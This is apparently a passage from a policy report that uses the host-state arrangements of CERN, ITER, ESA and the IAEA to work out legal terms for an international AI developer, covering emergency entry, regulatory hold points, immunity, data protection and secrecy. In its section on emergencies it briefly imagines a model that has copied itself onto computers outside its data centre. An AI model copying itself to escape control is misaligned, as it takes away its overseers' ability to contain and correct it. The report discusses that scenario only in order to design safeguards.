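In November 2010, France, Switzerland and CERN replaced these arrangements with a single agreement, the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (Swiss Federal Council, 2010). CERN writes its own radiation and safety rules for the whole site. The French and Swiss regulators then certify in writing that these rules give guarantees equivalent to those of their national regulations, and they must take CERN's operating needs into account. For a new machine, CERN submits an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage, and a fuller file before it switches the machine on.

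The regulators also visit the site. The three parties meet at least twice a year and agree on dates and topics, although the regulators can ask for extra visits if circumstances require. After each visit, the regulators send a letter of observations and requests that CERN must answer. CERN must report any significant radiation event to them at once.

The agreement gives the regulators no power to fine CERN or close a machine. A dispute goes first to the president of the CERN Council, who can try to settle it or pass it to the Council, and then to a single arbitrator. The regulators have more leverage over what enters and leaves CERN, because it needs national permits to import or export radioactive material and only the host states can dispose of its radioactive waste. The French regulator, ASN, described the agreement in stronger terms than Roy might have liked. Its *France signs a tripartite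 agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) welcomed a common legal basis "for the control of CERN".

ITER, which is in southern France, chose the opposite solution and accepted French nuclear regulation.

Certification would suit an AI developer in that it allows a single set of rules across two countries, written by the people who understand the machine. Regulators can judge equivalence for radiation because the limits are numbers and both hosts start from the same international recommendations. But before a host could certify an AI developer's rules, it would need its own detailed rules on training and running advanced models to compare them with.

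Inspection visits are a further difficulty. Roy noted that the French experts who reviewed the collider also advised on military installations. This did no harm at a laboratory that publishes its results, but at an AI developer, inspectors who also work in national defence would be an obvious way for secrets to leak. The developer could show them test results and security procedures on its own machines without giving them access to the weights.

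### Could a host enter because it feared a model?

Suppose an AI developer had agreements like CERN's, and its host state's security service concluded that a newly trained model could help people shut down power grids. Suppose also that the developer disagreed and kept the model running.

CERN's hosts have a separate agreement for emergencies, the United Nations' *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016). When "a serious accident, a fire or other similar event" has occurred and requires immediate action to protect people or a host's security, emergency crews may enter on their own initiative. The agreement treats the Director-General's consent as given. CERN normally commands the operation, but a host that considers its security at risk can take command. It must then consult CERN about its methods and their effects on the installations.

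These terms would probably not cover the power-grid model, because a worrying test result is not an accident that has already happened. If the model had copied itself to computers outside the data centre, the host could argue that this was a "similar event", although the negotiators were clearly thinking of smoke and injured people.

The host would therefore have to rely on its security clause. Article 26 of the 1955 agreement preserves the government's right to take all useful or appropriate precautions ("toutes les précautions utiles") for Switzerland's security. If the government considers it necessary to use the clause, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that they can agree on measures to protect CERN's interests.

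The wording gives the government a good case for entry. "Nothing in the agreement" includes Article 3, which makes the premises inviolable. The government decides for itself when to use the clause, and in an urgent case it could act before contacting CERN. The talks that follow concern how to protect CERN, and the government does not need CERN's agreement to the security measure. The word "utiles" ("useful") is also an easy test to meet, because a measure can be useful even if a milder one would have worked.

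The main argument against a right of entry is that it would leave little of Article 3. Governments rarely want to enter a laboratory without some reason they could call security, so inviolability would seldom protect CERN when it needed protection. Arbitrators try to avoid readings that make a promise empty. The later agreements give the argument some support. The security article in the 2010 safety agreement names only one measure, a request to CERN to suspend operations, although the three parties could have named a closure order or forced entry. The agreement on emergencies also specifies when consent counts as given, which would be partly unnecessary if the hosts could already enter whenever they felt threatened. But neither text settles the question. The 2010 article says that measures "may include" a request, so others are possible, and both agreements leave the original security clauses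 intact.

The better view is that the clause allows entry as a last resort, when the danger is serious and close and the organisation will not or cannot deal with it. Once inside, officials may take "precautions", meaning steps that reduce a danger. Switching off the computers would qualify, and so might sealing the room where the weights are. Copying the weights would be very hard to defend, because a second copy of a dangerous model in government hands adds to the danger. Searching the files for information on another member's research would not be a precaution. France's clause uses the broader word "measures", which would make a wider range of actions easier for a host to defend.

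The developer would have to make these arguments afterwards. The arbitrators set their own procedure and might take months, and no award could undo a government's copying. CERN can accept this risk because a host would gain little by raiding it. An AI developer should negotiate a narrower clause. The clause could list what a host may do, beginning with a request to suspend a model, and could let officials cut the power but forbid them to copy or remove weights. It could also give representatives of other member states the right to be present whenever officials enter, and require an arbitrator to rule within days. Hosts would resist some of this. No government is likely to give up its right to act against what it sees as an immediate threat to its people, and a clause that required this would probably fail in an emergency.

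### A data centre under two hosts

CERN's agreements give only limited support to the idea that a second host state would protect the developer from the first. Under the Franco-Swiss convention, each state takes the security measures it judges necessary on its own side of the border. The two governments may consult each other and CERN, but they do not have to. Neither can veto the other's measures, so a second host adds a second government that can take them.

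A developer's gain from operating in two countries depends on how it divides the model. If each side holds a complete copy of the weights, the developer can keep working when one host shuts its half, but either government could obtain the whole model by entering the part on its own territory. Splitting the weights between the two sides prevents either government from taking the model alone, but lets either one stop it from running. CERN's collider resembles the divided model because it runs under both countries and cannot work with half its ring closed. The same choice would arise under Forethought's plan to put half the computing in the United States.

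Having two hosts also makes the arrangement easier to break. If Switzerland ended its agreement with CERN, the rules on police, contractors and the border would lapse too, although CERN's agreement with France would continue. Two years' notice is short for CERN, which cannot move its tunnel. An AI developer could send its weights abroad in hours and its chips in weeks, if the host allowed it. Whether a host must allow an orderly departure was disputed over the World Health Organization's office in Alexandria. The 1955 agreement exempts CERN's publications from Swiss export restrictions, and an AI developer would need the same exemption for its weights and chips.

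## ITER and ESA: when local safety, labour and data law applies inside

ITER, the fusion project at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, promised to obey its host's safety law, whereas CERN writes its own safety rules and its two hosts certify them. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed ITER's founding agreement in Paris in November 2006. They are building a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine in which magnets will hold a gas so hot that hydrogen atoms fuse and release energy. The reaction also gives off neutrons, which make the surrounding steel radioactive, and one of the fuels is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

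ITER's formal protections are about as strong as CERN's. The ITER Organization lists inviolable premises and archives, immunity from jurisdiction and execution, and immunity from "any form of administrative or provisional constraint". But Article 14 of the 2006 agreement, reproduced in the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), requires it to observe French law on licensing, nuclear safety, radiation, nuclear materials, the health and safety of workers and the public, the environment, and security against deliberate harm such as sabotage. The list does not include general labour law or data protection.

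### A French licence holder

A decree of November 2012 authorised ITER to create "basic nuclear installation" number 174, and ITER has since had the ordinary duties of a French nuclear operator. Every year it publishes a safety report, as a French transparency law requires, and asks a local information commission for an opinion on the report. It also needs permission to draw water and discharge waste water during construction, and the French nuclear regulator was still reviewing its application in 2025.

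The regulator, called ASN until it merged with its technical advisers in 2025 and became ASNR, also inspects ITER, and did so five times in 2025. On 30 July 2026 its inspectors arrived unannounced to check how ITER records and corrects manufacturing faults (ASNR, *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 30 juillet 2026*, 2026). They sampled the paperwork, toured part of the building site and found the work broadly satisfactory. They also made four demands, including that ITER explain how it checks the welds on the housings of the machines that will heat the gas. ASNR gave ITER two months to reply and said it would publish the letter online.

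### The hold on the reactor vessel

ASN's most important power is to stop construction at certain stages. In November 2013 it set several "hold points", which ITER may pass only after proving that the next step is safe. One covers the assembly of the vacuum vessel, the steel ring that will contain the fusion reaction. The ring has nine sectors of 440 tonnes each, which are hard to separate once welded together.

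ITER asked for permission on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. A week before the deadline, in ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), the regulator refused. Several of its reasons were connected:

- ITER's maps of expected radiation did not show that workers would be safe. They did not properly account for steel becoming more radioactive over the years, and ITER's planned neutron output was higher than the maximum used in the design.
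- ITER had not finished designing the shielding. Thicker shielding would protect people better, but it would also be heavier.
- The machine stands on a concrete slab over earthquake bearings. ITER's model of the slab left out recent changes in weight, and also left out a defect already visible on site, where the slab had come away from some of the bearings.
- The first two vessel sectors were out of shape where they were supposed to meet, so ASN could not be sure that ITER's methods for welding them and checking the welds would work.

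The slab problem dated from 2014, when ASN let ITER pour the concrete on condition that it later prove the slab could carry everything placed on it. In 2022, ASN found that ITER had not yet done so. It asked for a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and a complete new application. It also urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on the misshapen sectors.

ITER's managers expected a short interruption. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, called hold points a customary part of nuclear regulation and reported no effect on the schedule up to then. Alain Bécoulet, who led the engineering work, predicted in Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (2022) that ASN would lift the hold by early autumn. He blamed the radiation dispute on ITER's "overscrupulousness" in sending a very detailed model when ASN wanted stable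 figures with margins.

The hold is still in force. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* described the halt as brief, but ASNR's report on 2025 still listed vessel assembly as a step that needed the regulator's authorisation. ITER planned to apply again in 2026.

### What the hold cost in time

The hold has lasted almost five years, but the delay it caused is probably much shorter. In February 2022, a European Commission official estimated that ITER was already at least 17 months late, not counting the hold, and Bécoulet blamed the pandemic for about 20 months of delay. ITER also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the vessel's thermal shields. In July 2023, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (2023), it removed the only sector it had installed from the assembly pit for repairs. ITER would have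 had to stop for these repairs even if ASN had approved the welding.

Under the schedule that ITER presented in 2024, research starts in 2034 and operation with full fusion fuel starts in 2039, four years later than previously planned. The director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, put the extra cost at €5 billion. None of the published accounts shows how much of this was due to the regulator rather than to the pandemic, the cracked pipes and the manufacturing faults.

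ITER has also rearranged the work so that the hold matters less. It is allowed to lower sectors into the pit without ASNR's authorisation, and in a later presentation Bécoulet reported a plan to weld all nine at once instead of in groups of three. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported the sixth sector in place in July. The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two are due by the middle of 2027. The hold could then start to delay the work directly. If ASNR again has a year to decide, it might not answer an application made in December 2026 until months after the last sector is in place.

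Two changes since 2022 have made the regulation fit the machine better. First, Barabaschi's team found that it could not produce a conclusive safety case for the project's whole lifetime, so it proposed to make the case in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next. Second, according to ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026), ASNR agreed on 14 April 2026 to take the vessel out of the French rules for nuclear pressure equipment, while keeping its oversight of nuclear safety. Those rules implement a European directive and assume a reactor full of pressurised water, but magnetic forces matter far more than water pressure in ITER's vessel. Barabaschi had made the issue a priority shortly after he took office in 2022.

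### Obeying the law without answering to the courts

ASN, the French nuclear regulator, could stop ITER from assembling its reactor vessel even though ITER is immune from administrative constraint. That immunity removes only the usual means of enforcing the law, such as court orders, fines and police action, and ASN did not need them. ITER had agreed to observe French licensing law, which requires permission to assemble a reactor vessel, and ASN withheld permission.

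Immunity would have mattered if ITER had welded the sectors anyway. ASN can normally sanction an operator that ignores it, and a French prosecutor could bring charges. Both would probably have needed a waiver from the ITER Council, where all seven members sit, to act against ITER. The Council waives immunity when it considers that immunity would impede justice and that a waiver would not harm the organisation's purposes or interests. Without a waiver, France could have complained that ITER was breaking the agreement, but could not have used ordinary legal means to force it to stop.

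France has other ways to discourage refusal. The companies that do much of the work on site have no immunity, so a welding firm could not rely on ITER's status if it broke French safety law. ITER will also need ASNR's approval to operate the machine, and ASNR would be unlikely to give it if ITER had ignored its orders.

ITER's premises are inviolable, yet safety inspectors arrive without notice. The natural reading is that ITER consented in advance when it accepted French licensing law, which includes inspection. The agreement also requires ITER to help the authorities ensure that it observes that law. This consent covers safety inspections but would not extend to tax officials or to police looking for a document.

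An organisation that adopts its host's law also adopts that law's weaknesses. ITER originally meant to line its vessel with beryllium, a toxic metal that can cause a severe lung disease. Kathryn Creek, a beryllium specialist who resigned from ITER, told Physics Today that France's limit on workers' exposure was ten times the American and EU limits. ITER later replaced the beryllium with tungsten, a change French law would not have required. Its head of science, Tim Luce, gave the needs of future power plants as the main reason and workers' exposure as a secondary one.

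### ESA and the contractors at Darmstadt

The European Space Agency (ESA) has its headquarters in Paris and centres in the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the United Kingdom. Annex I of its 1975 convention sets out its basic immunities for all member states, so ESA did not have to negotiate them separately for each site. The annex requires ESA to cooperate with national authorities so that rules on matters such as explosives, public health and labour inspection are observed. This duty to cooperate is vaguer than ITER's duty to obey. A labour inspector can ask for ESA's cooperation, but ESA does not need a licence from the inspector.

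The most important dispute about ESA's status concerned two British men, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy. They had worked since 1977 at the Darmstadt centre, from which ESA controls its satellites, but always under contracts with outside firms. When the last of these firms ended the arrangement in 1990, they sued ESA in the local labour court. They argued that they had become ESA employees under German law on temporary labour, which can make a worker an employee of the business that uses him if a supplier hires him out unlawfully. ESA invoked its immunity, and German labour courts at all three levels declined to hear the case.

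Waite and Kennedy could not take ESA to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints only against states. They complained instead that Germany had denied them access to a court, a right protected by Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the Court accepted that immunity limited this right and that the limit had a legitimate aim, since immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments. The Court still had to decide whether the limit was proportionate.

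The Court gave weight to whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights, and found that they did. Since they claimed to be ESA staff, they could have gone to ESA's independent appeals board for staff disputes. They could also have sought redress from the firms that supplied them. The judges unanimously found no violation, adding that proportionality could not require an international organisation to litigate in national courts over employment conditions set by national labour law.

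The Court's reasoning is weakest where it relies on ESA's appeals board, which existed for staff. ESA denied that Waite and Kennedy were staff, so the board might well have turned them away, and the Court did not require proof that it would have heard them. Still, the judgment put pressure on organisations to give claimants an alternative to national courts. States cannot escape their human rights duties by handing work to an international body, so a national court may have to ask whether that body offers such an alternative.

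### How later courts applied the test

Belgian courts took the test further. A former employee of the Western European Union, a defence alliance with offices in Brussels, sued it over her dismissal. The alliance had an internal appeals commission, but the Brussels labour court of appeal found it inadequate because the alliance's own council appointed the members for only two years, a party could not object to a particular member, and hearings were not public. The court therefore refused immunity, and Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld the decision in 2009 in *Western European Union v. Siedler*.

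Dutch courts faced a harder case because the claimants were trade unions. The European Patent Organisation, which grants patents from offices in Munich and The Hague, restricted staff strikes in 2013 and blocked union emails. Staff can take complaints to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, but a union cannot bring a case there in its own name. In February 2015 the court of appeal in The Hague held that the unions had no reasonable alternative, so it rejected the organisation's claim of immunity and ordered it to lift the restrictions. The Dutch justice minister then told bailiffs not to enforce the order, saying that enforcement would breach international law.

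The Dutch Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2017. It considered that individual staff and their elected representatives could challenge the same rules at the tribunal, and that this protected the unions' interests well enough. The tribunal ruled in July 2022 that the strike restrictions were unlawful, so staff did have the remedy the Supreme Court had assumed, although it took nine years to obtain.

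The European Court of Human Rights has been undemanding about what counts as an alternative to national courts. The patent office rejected a disabled German job applicant as medically unfit, and he had no access to its internal appeals or to the tribunal. In *Klausecker v. Germany* (2015), the Court considered the office's offer of arbitration sufficient. The Court does not always require an alternative. In 2013 it accepted the UN's immunity from a claim by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, although they had nowhere else to bring it, because the claim concerned a peacekeeping mission under the Security Council.

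European courts usually uphold an organisation's immunity from employment claims if it has a decent staff tribunal, but may not if the tribunal is poor. An AI developer that relied on engineers from outside firms should expect claims like Waite and Kennedy's. It could reduce the risk to its immunity by opening its tribunal to people who claim to be staff, and by offering arbitration to contractors' employees who worked on its premises.

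### Personal data

International organisations generally handle personal data under their own rules. ESA has a data protection framework with its own supervisory authority, and the European Patent Organisation has a similar one. A researcher who thinks ESA has misused a medical record would complain under ESA's rules, not to the German or Dutch regulator.

It is unsettled whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds ITER and ESA. The regulation applies to any body that processes personal data through an establishment in the EU, and it does not exempt international organisations. This suggests that ESA's German centre falls under the GDPR, and that immunity only prevents regulators from enforcing it there.

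But the GDPR's chapter on sending data out of the EU's legal space treats international organisations like foreign countries. Under it, the European Commission can declare an organisation's data protection adequate, which lets European companies send it data freely. The Commission did this for the European Patent Organisation in July 2025. That decision would have had little point if the organisation, which has its headquarters in Munich, were already fully subject to the GDPR. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, leave the matter open, stating that the GDPR applies without prejudice to the immunities of international organisations.

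An AI developer would handle far more personal data than a space agency, because the text used to train models contains many names and private details. Suppose a French woman wanted her old forum posts removed from a training set. A French company would have to respond to her request under the GDPR, and the regulator could fine it for failing to do so properly. An international developer in the same town might owe her only what its own rules required. A European company that sold it the posts would still be bound by the GDPR and need a lawful basis for the transfer. The GDPR would therefore affect the developer mainly through its suppliers, giving it a practical reason to seek a decision like the patent office's.

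### The EU AI Act's narrow exemption

Article 2(4) of the EU's 2024 AI Act exempts international organisations only when they use AI systems as part of cooperation with the EU or its members on law enforcement or justice, and only if they adequately protect people's fundamental rights. A body like Interpol might qualify, but an organisation that builds advanced models would not.

Other exemptions might help at first. The Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research, or testing before a model reaches the market. It also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A laboratory that only trained and studied models could rely on the research exemption, but probably not once it licensed a model to companies in the EU, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose.

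The Act defines a provider broadly enough to include a public body that gives its models away. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", a threshold one hundredth of that in Forethought's draft treaty. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

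If the developer's treaty did not deal with the Act, the Commission could rely on the Act's wording and the developer on its immunity, as in the dispute over the GDPR. The Commission's position would be stronger if all the members were EU states, because they could not agree among themselves to set aside EU law, and weaker if the United States or Japan were members, because they never accepted the Act. ITER's founders avoided such a dispute over nuclear safety by settling the question in their treaty, and the founders of an AI developer could do the same for the Act.

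### Should a host's AI regulator be able to stop a model?

Some of ITER's arrangement could carry over to an AI developer with little difficulty. A large data centre has backup generators, cooling water, high-voltage equipment and hundreds of workers, and an accident would mostly hurt people nearby. The host state already has inspectors for these hazards, and they can do their work without learning how the models are built. The developer should observe the host's law on building, fire, environment and safety at work, and let its inspectors in.

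It is less clear that a host should be able to place a hold on the models themselves, such as barring the developer from starting a training run or releasing a model until it has proved that doing so is safe.

ITER's experience supports such a power. In 2022 its managers expected permission within months, and one of them thought the trouble lay in how they had presented their data. Nearly five years later ITER still has no permission and has conceded that it cannot yet make a complete safety case. The regulator's judgement that ITER was not ready has proved much more accurate than the managers' forecasts. The members on the ITER Council had paid for the machine and wanted to see it running, so they were badly placed to make that judgement themselves. The members of an AI developer would be under similar pressure, and perhaps more if rivals were close behind.

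Hold points also suit a technology that is new to everyone. ASN had never regulated a fusion reactor of ITER's size, but it could act without a complete set of fusion rules. It identified the steps that would be hard to reverse and made ITER justify each one. The comparable steps for an AI developer would be releasing model weights, offering a model to outside users and letting it act on the open internet.

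The strongest objection is that applying local law gives the host power over a project it shares with other members. Through the hold, the French nuclear regulator, ASN, stopped work that seven members were paying for, including on sectors that South Korea had built. The others could tolerate this because ASN is independent of the government and France has no rival project that would gain from the delay. The host of an AI developer, however, might have national companies competing with it. Under Forethought's plan, half the computing would be in the United States, home to most of those companies. If an American regulator held back the joint project for sound safety reasons, the other members would still find it hard to believe that those were its only reasons.

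Secrecy is another difficulty. ASN needed detailed knowledge of the design to make its case, and it publishes its inspection letters. This openness does little harm at ITER, where France already shares in the project's knowledge through the EU. An AI regulator would need to see test results and safeguards, and perhaps training methods, which could be the developer's most valuable secrets after the weights.

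ITER spent years getting a rule for water-filled reactors lifted because it did not fit ITER's machine, and ASN had a year to examine each application. Leading AI laboratories release new models every few months, so a year's review could leave a model obsolete before anyone used it. This is a stronger reason for short deadlines than for abolishing holds, because the inconvenience of a review does not make a dangerous model safer.

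Finally, a host has a special claim to regulate a reactor because its people live next to it. An AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid could do damage anywhere, so citizens of the other members would be as exposed as the host's own. Yet they would have no say over a host regulator that was too lenient.

On balance, an AI developer needs an outside body that can stop it at a few listed steps, but the host's regulator should not be that body on its own. The treaty could give this power to a small panel of safety experts, including one from the host, who serve fixed terms and take no instructions from governments or the developer's management. They would test models on the developer's machines and take no copies. Because creating the panel would take time, the host's regulator could do the job in the first years under the same conditions, if it had the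 expertise.

The treaty would also have to specify what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. At ITER, the step stays forbidden. For an AI developer, this rule would let the panel block a model by doing nothing, but automatic approval would let a dangerous model be released because the experts were overworked. The safer choice is to keep the step forbidden and let the developer take the delay to an arbitrator, who could order the panel to decide within days but could not approve the model.

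## The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna: an organisation that holds states' secrets

The French regulator that inspects ITER publishes its letters to the operator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects nuclear plants, but it keeps most of what it learns secret because few governments would admit its inspectors otherwise. Its best-known task is to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a safeguards agreement with each state, its inspectors measure uranium, install cameras and seals, and take samples. ABC 17 News reported in December 2025 that the agency had 181 member states and about 2,500 employees.

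### Where its status comes from

Article XV of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty of 1956, gives the agency the legal capacity and immunities "necessary for the exercise of its functions" on every member's territory. The article binds all members to this standard, known as functional necessity, but leaves the details to separate agreements.

The most detailed of these is the headquarters agreement that the agency and Austria signed in December 1957, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). Section 9 makes the seat inviolable, and Austrian officials may not enter it on duty "except with the consent of, and under conditions approved by, the Director General". The agency could therefore let detectives investigate a theft in the canteen but keep them away from the inspection files. Under Section 10, Austria must "exercise due diligence"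 to stop people from forcing their way in or causing disturbances just outside.

Austrian law and Austrian courts govern what happens inside the headquarters unless the agreement provides otherwise. Section 8 makes an important exception. It lets the agency make regulations for the conditions it needs to do its work, and "No laws of the Republic of Austria which are inconsistent with a regulation" apply there, to the extent of the conflict. If Austrian law made employers keep staff emails for ten years, for example, an agency rule that deleted them after one year would prevail. Austria could take the matter to three arbitrators, but the agency's rule would stay in force until they decided. The only rules the agency cannot override in this way are reasonable fire and sanitary rules.

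The agency also has better terms than CERN on security and termination. Switzerland may take any useful precaution for its own security, whereas Austria may take precautions only "without prejudice to the independent and proper working of the IAEA". It would be hard to remove the agency's servers without such prejudice. Switzerland can end its agreement with CERN on two years' notice, whereas Austria's agreement with the agency ends only if both sides consent or the agency moves its headquarters out of Austria.

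Outside Austria, the agency relies on the 1959 *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The agreement protects the agency's property and archives wherever they are. It also protects travelling inspectors from arrest and from seizure of their baggage and papers, as far as their work requires. A state that thinks the agency has abused an immunity may withhold it only after consultations and a finding of abuse, and never in a way that stops the agency from doing its main work. Disputes go to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion both sides must accept.

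Members join the 1959 agreement one by one and can attach reservations. Bulgaria joined in 1968 but refused to let disputes go to the Court without the consent of the parties, a position it partly withdrew in 1994. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) lists 100 parties as of March 2025, including Iran, a party since 1974. Austria is not a party but has its own agreement. The United States, France and Israel are not parties either, so there the agency has to rely on Article XV's general promise and whatever national law provides. An AI developer's founders should avoid this gap by setting out its privileges and immunities in an annex to the founding convention, as the European Space Agency's founders did.

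### How it keeps secrets

The Statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments or to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn at work. The staff regulations extend the duty of secrecy past the end of employment. The agency also classifies its documents by sensitivity.

The agency's standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972, limits who may see inspection data. The agency may not pass the data to any other state. It may give specific information to its 35-member Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as much as that work requires. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on that state's premises and leave them there.

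The agency applies the same caution at its laboratories in Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, where it analyses samples from inspections. It codes the samples so that the analysts do not know which country each sample came from. The 1957 agreement lets the agency run research facilities outside its headquarters, but if a facility might endanger health, safety or property, the agency must agree on safeguards with the Austrian authorities. The laboratories have had their own agreement since the 1980s.

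The board is a weak point for confidentiality. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is marked "For official use only", as such reports usually are, but journalists often see them within hours. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) quoted a confidential report on the day members received it. The agency cannot search diplomats' briefcases, and states that want to put pressure on Iran have an obvious motive to leak such reports.

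### The quarrel with Iran

In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, the agency told its members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called this "bad" and contrary to the spirit of cooperation, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported that Grossi dated the incident back several years. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, noted that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask, which a government can use to rehearse its answers and clean up the site.

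Iran called the charge "slander" in its official reply, IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and demanded that the agency withdraw it. Iranian sources then accused the agency of passing Iran's classified letters to Israel, but offered little proof. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described one released document as an apparent planning memo for a university panel, and The Jerusalem Post found that others were public records of Grossi's visits.

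The agency had a good legal argument against Iran. The 1959 agreement, which Iran has accepted, makes all documents belonging to the agency inviolable wherever they are. The European Central Bank's dispute with Slovenia concerned how far such a rule covers electronic copies. The agency could have sought the International Court's opinion but did not. It would have gained little from one, because the case might have taken years and Iran would still have known the questions.

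Relations between Iran and the agency then worsened, mostly for other reasons. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, on grounds that went far beyond the documents. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in, bombing nuclear sites. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency (IAEA, 2025). By February 2026 inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged sites at least once, according to Newsday, but Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". New American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February.

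The agency has still not seen the bombed sites in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the latest quarter's only inspections were at the Bushehr power plant. Since June 2025, the agency has been unable to check Iran's last known stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

Confidentiality remains one of Iran's complaints. IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna protested that Grossi had spoken publicly about where its nuclear material was. This month's report also mentioned a letter about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, in which Iran asked the agency to keep what it knew from being "disclosed, misused or exploited". Iran seems to have feared that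 agency staff might sell the information.

### Refusing inspectors

The Statute requires the agency only to consult a state before choosing inspectors for it. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency also needs the state's consent. A state can reject an inspector when the agency proposes one, or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the board, which can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations.

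Iran used this power against inspectors from three European countries after their governments had acted against it on the board. In its 2025 reply it called the power a "sovereign prerogative" and pointed out that 125 inspectors remained assigned to it. The agency objected that Iran had removed experienced people and weakened the agency's work. That objection holds even with 125 inspectors left, since a few specialists may understand a country's plants far better than everyone else on the list. Iran had no evident complaint about the inspectors' own conduct and was punishing them for their governments' votes.

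### Immunity does not open doors

Immunity protects an inspector from arrest but gives no right to enter a building. Israel is a member of the agency, but its agreement with the agency does not cover its nuclear facility at Dimona. According to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*, inspectors monitor Israel's Soreq research centre but have no access to Dimona. The Statute's right of access "at all times to all places and data" applies only where states have asked for safeguards or accepted them as a condition of the agency's help.

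Iran has accepted much wider inspections. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). That obligation comes from Iran's safeguards agreement. The 1959 immunities are still in force for Iran, but they have not secured access for inspectors to any of the bombed sites.

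An international AI developer would need the right to enter other people's sites if it supervised its members' own large training runs, as Forethought's draft treaty proposes, but not if it only built models. Its treaty would then have to specify which data centres inspectors could enter and how quickly. Members should be able to object to individual inspectors, because an inspector may be a spy, but they should have to give reasons and meet a deadline, and they should never be able to reject everyone of one nationality.

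### What an AI developer could copy

Much of the Vienna agreement would suit an AI developer with little change, especially the conditional consent to entry, the narrow security clause and the lack of a unilateral right to withdraw. The developer could also copy the agency's practice of giving staff only the information they need. Engineers who prepare data do not need access to the finished model weights, just as the analysts at Seibersdorf do not need to know whose uranium they are measuring.

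Some terms would need changes:

- Austria's duty to protect the seat was written with intruders and crowds in mind. The agreement also forbids Austria to intercept the agency's communications. A developer would need its host to help defend it against hackers as well.
- In a power shortage, Austria must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of essential government bodies. This costs little for an office building, but a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so a host would probably insist on a limit.
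- Austria accepted Section 8 decades before it joined the European Union. A host that is already a member could probably offer the same power over national law only.

The rule on hazardous laboratories is also worth copying, since it gives the host a say over dangerous work only. The developer and its host could agree in advance on safeguards for experiments such as testing whether a model can design a virus.

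### What depended on having little to seize

Austria has never had much reason to raid the agency. The files would interest any intelligence service, but Austria has no nuclear weapons or nuclear power stations, and taking the files would not give it any uranium. A host that copied an AI model's weights would have the model itself. The agency's long and largely peaceful stay in Vienna is therefore weak evidence that a host would respect the same promises if it housed the world's most capable AI.

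The agency also protects secrets by not collecting them, for example by leaving sensitive drawings where they are, but an AI developer has to hold its own model weights.

An international AI developer would also find it harder than the agency to keep secrets from its own members. States accept that they cannot see each other's inspection data because the same rule protects their own. Members of an AI developer would have paid for the model and would expect to see it. The agency's experience with its board suggests that some technical details would leak if members' representatives received them.

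Former staff's duty of confidentiality would matter more to an AI development body than to the IAEA, since an inspector who reveals secrets may embarrass only one country. It would be no easier to enforce, because enforcement would still depend on a state willing to prosecute. Governments can also put pressure on their own nationals while they are still on the staff, as American loyalty checks at the United Nations showed.

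The agency's founders expected members to deposit nuclear material with it. They evidently did not think inviolability was enough to protect this material, because Article IX of the Statute requires the agency to guard it against "forcible seizure" and not to let large amounts build up in any one country or region. Members deposited very little. The agency's main stock today is a reserve of reactor fuel material in Kazakhstan, which would need much further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

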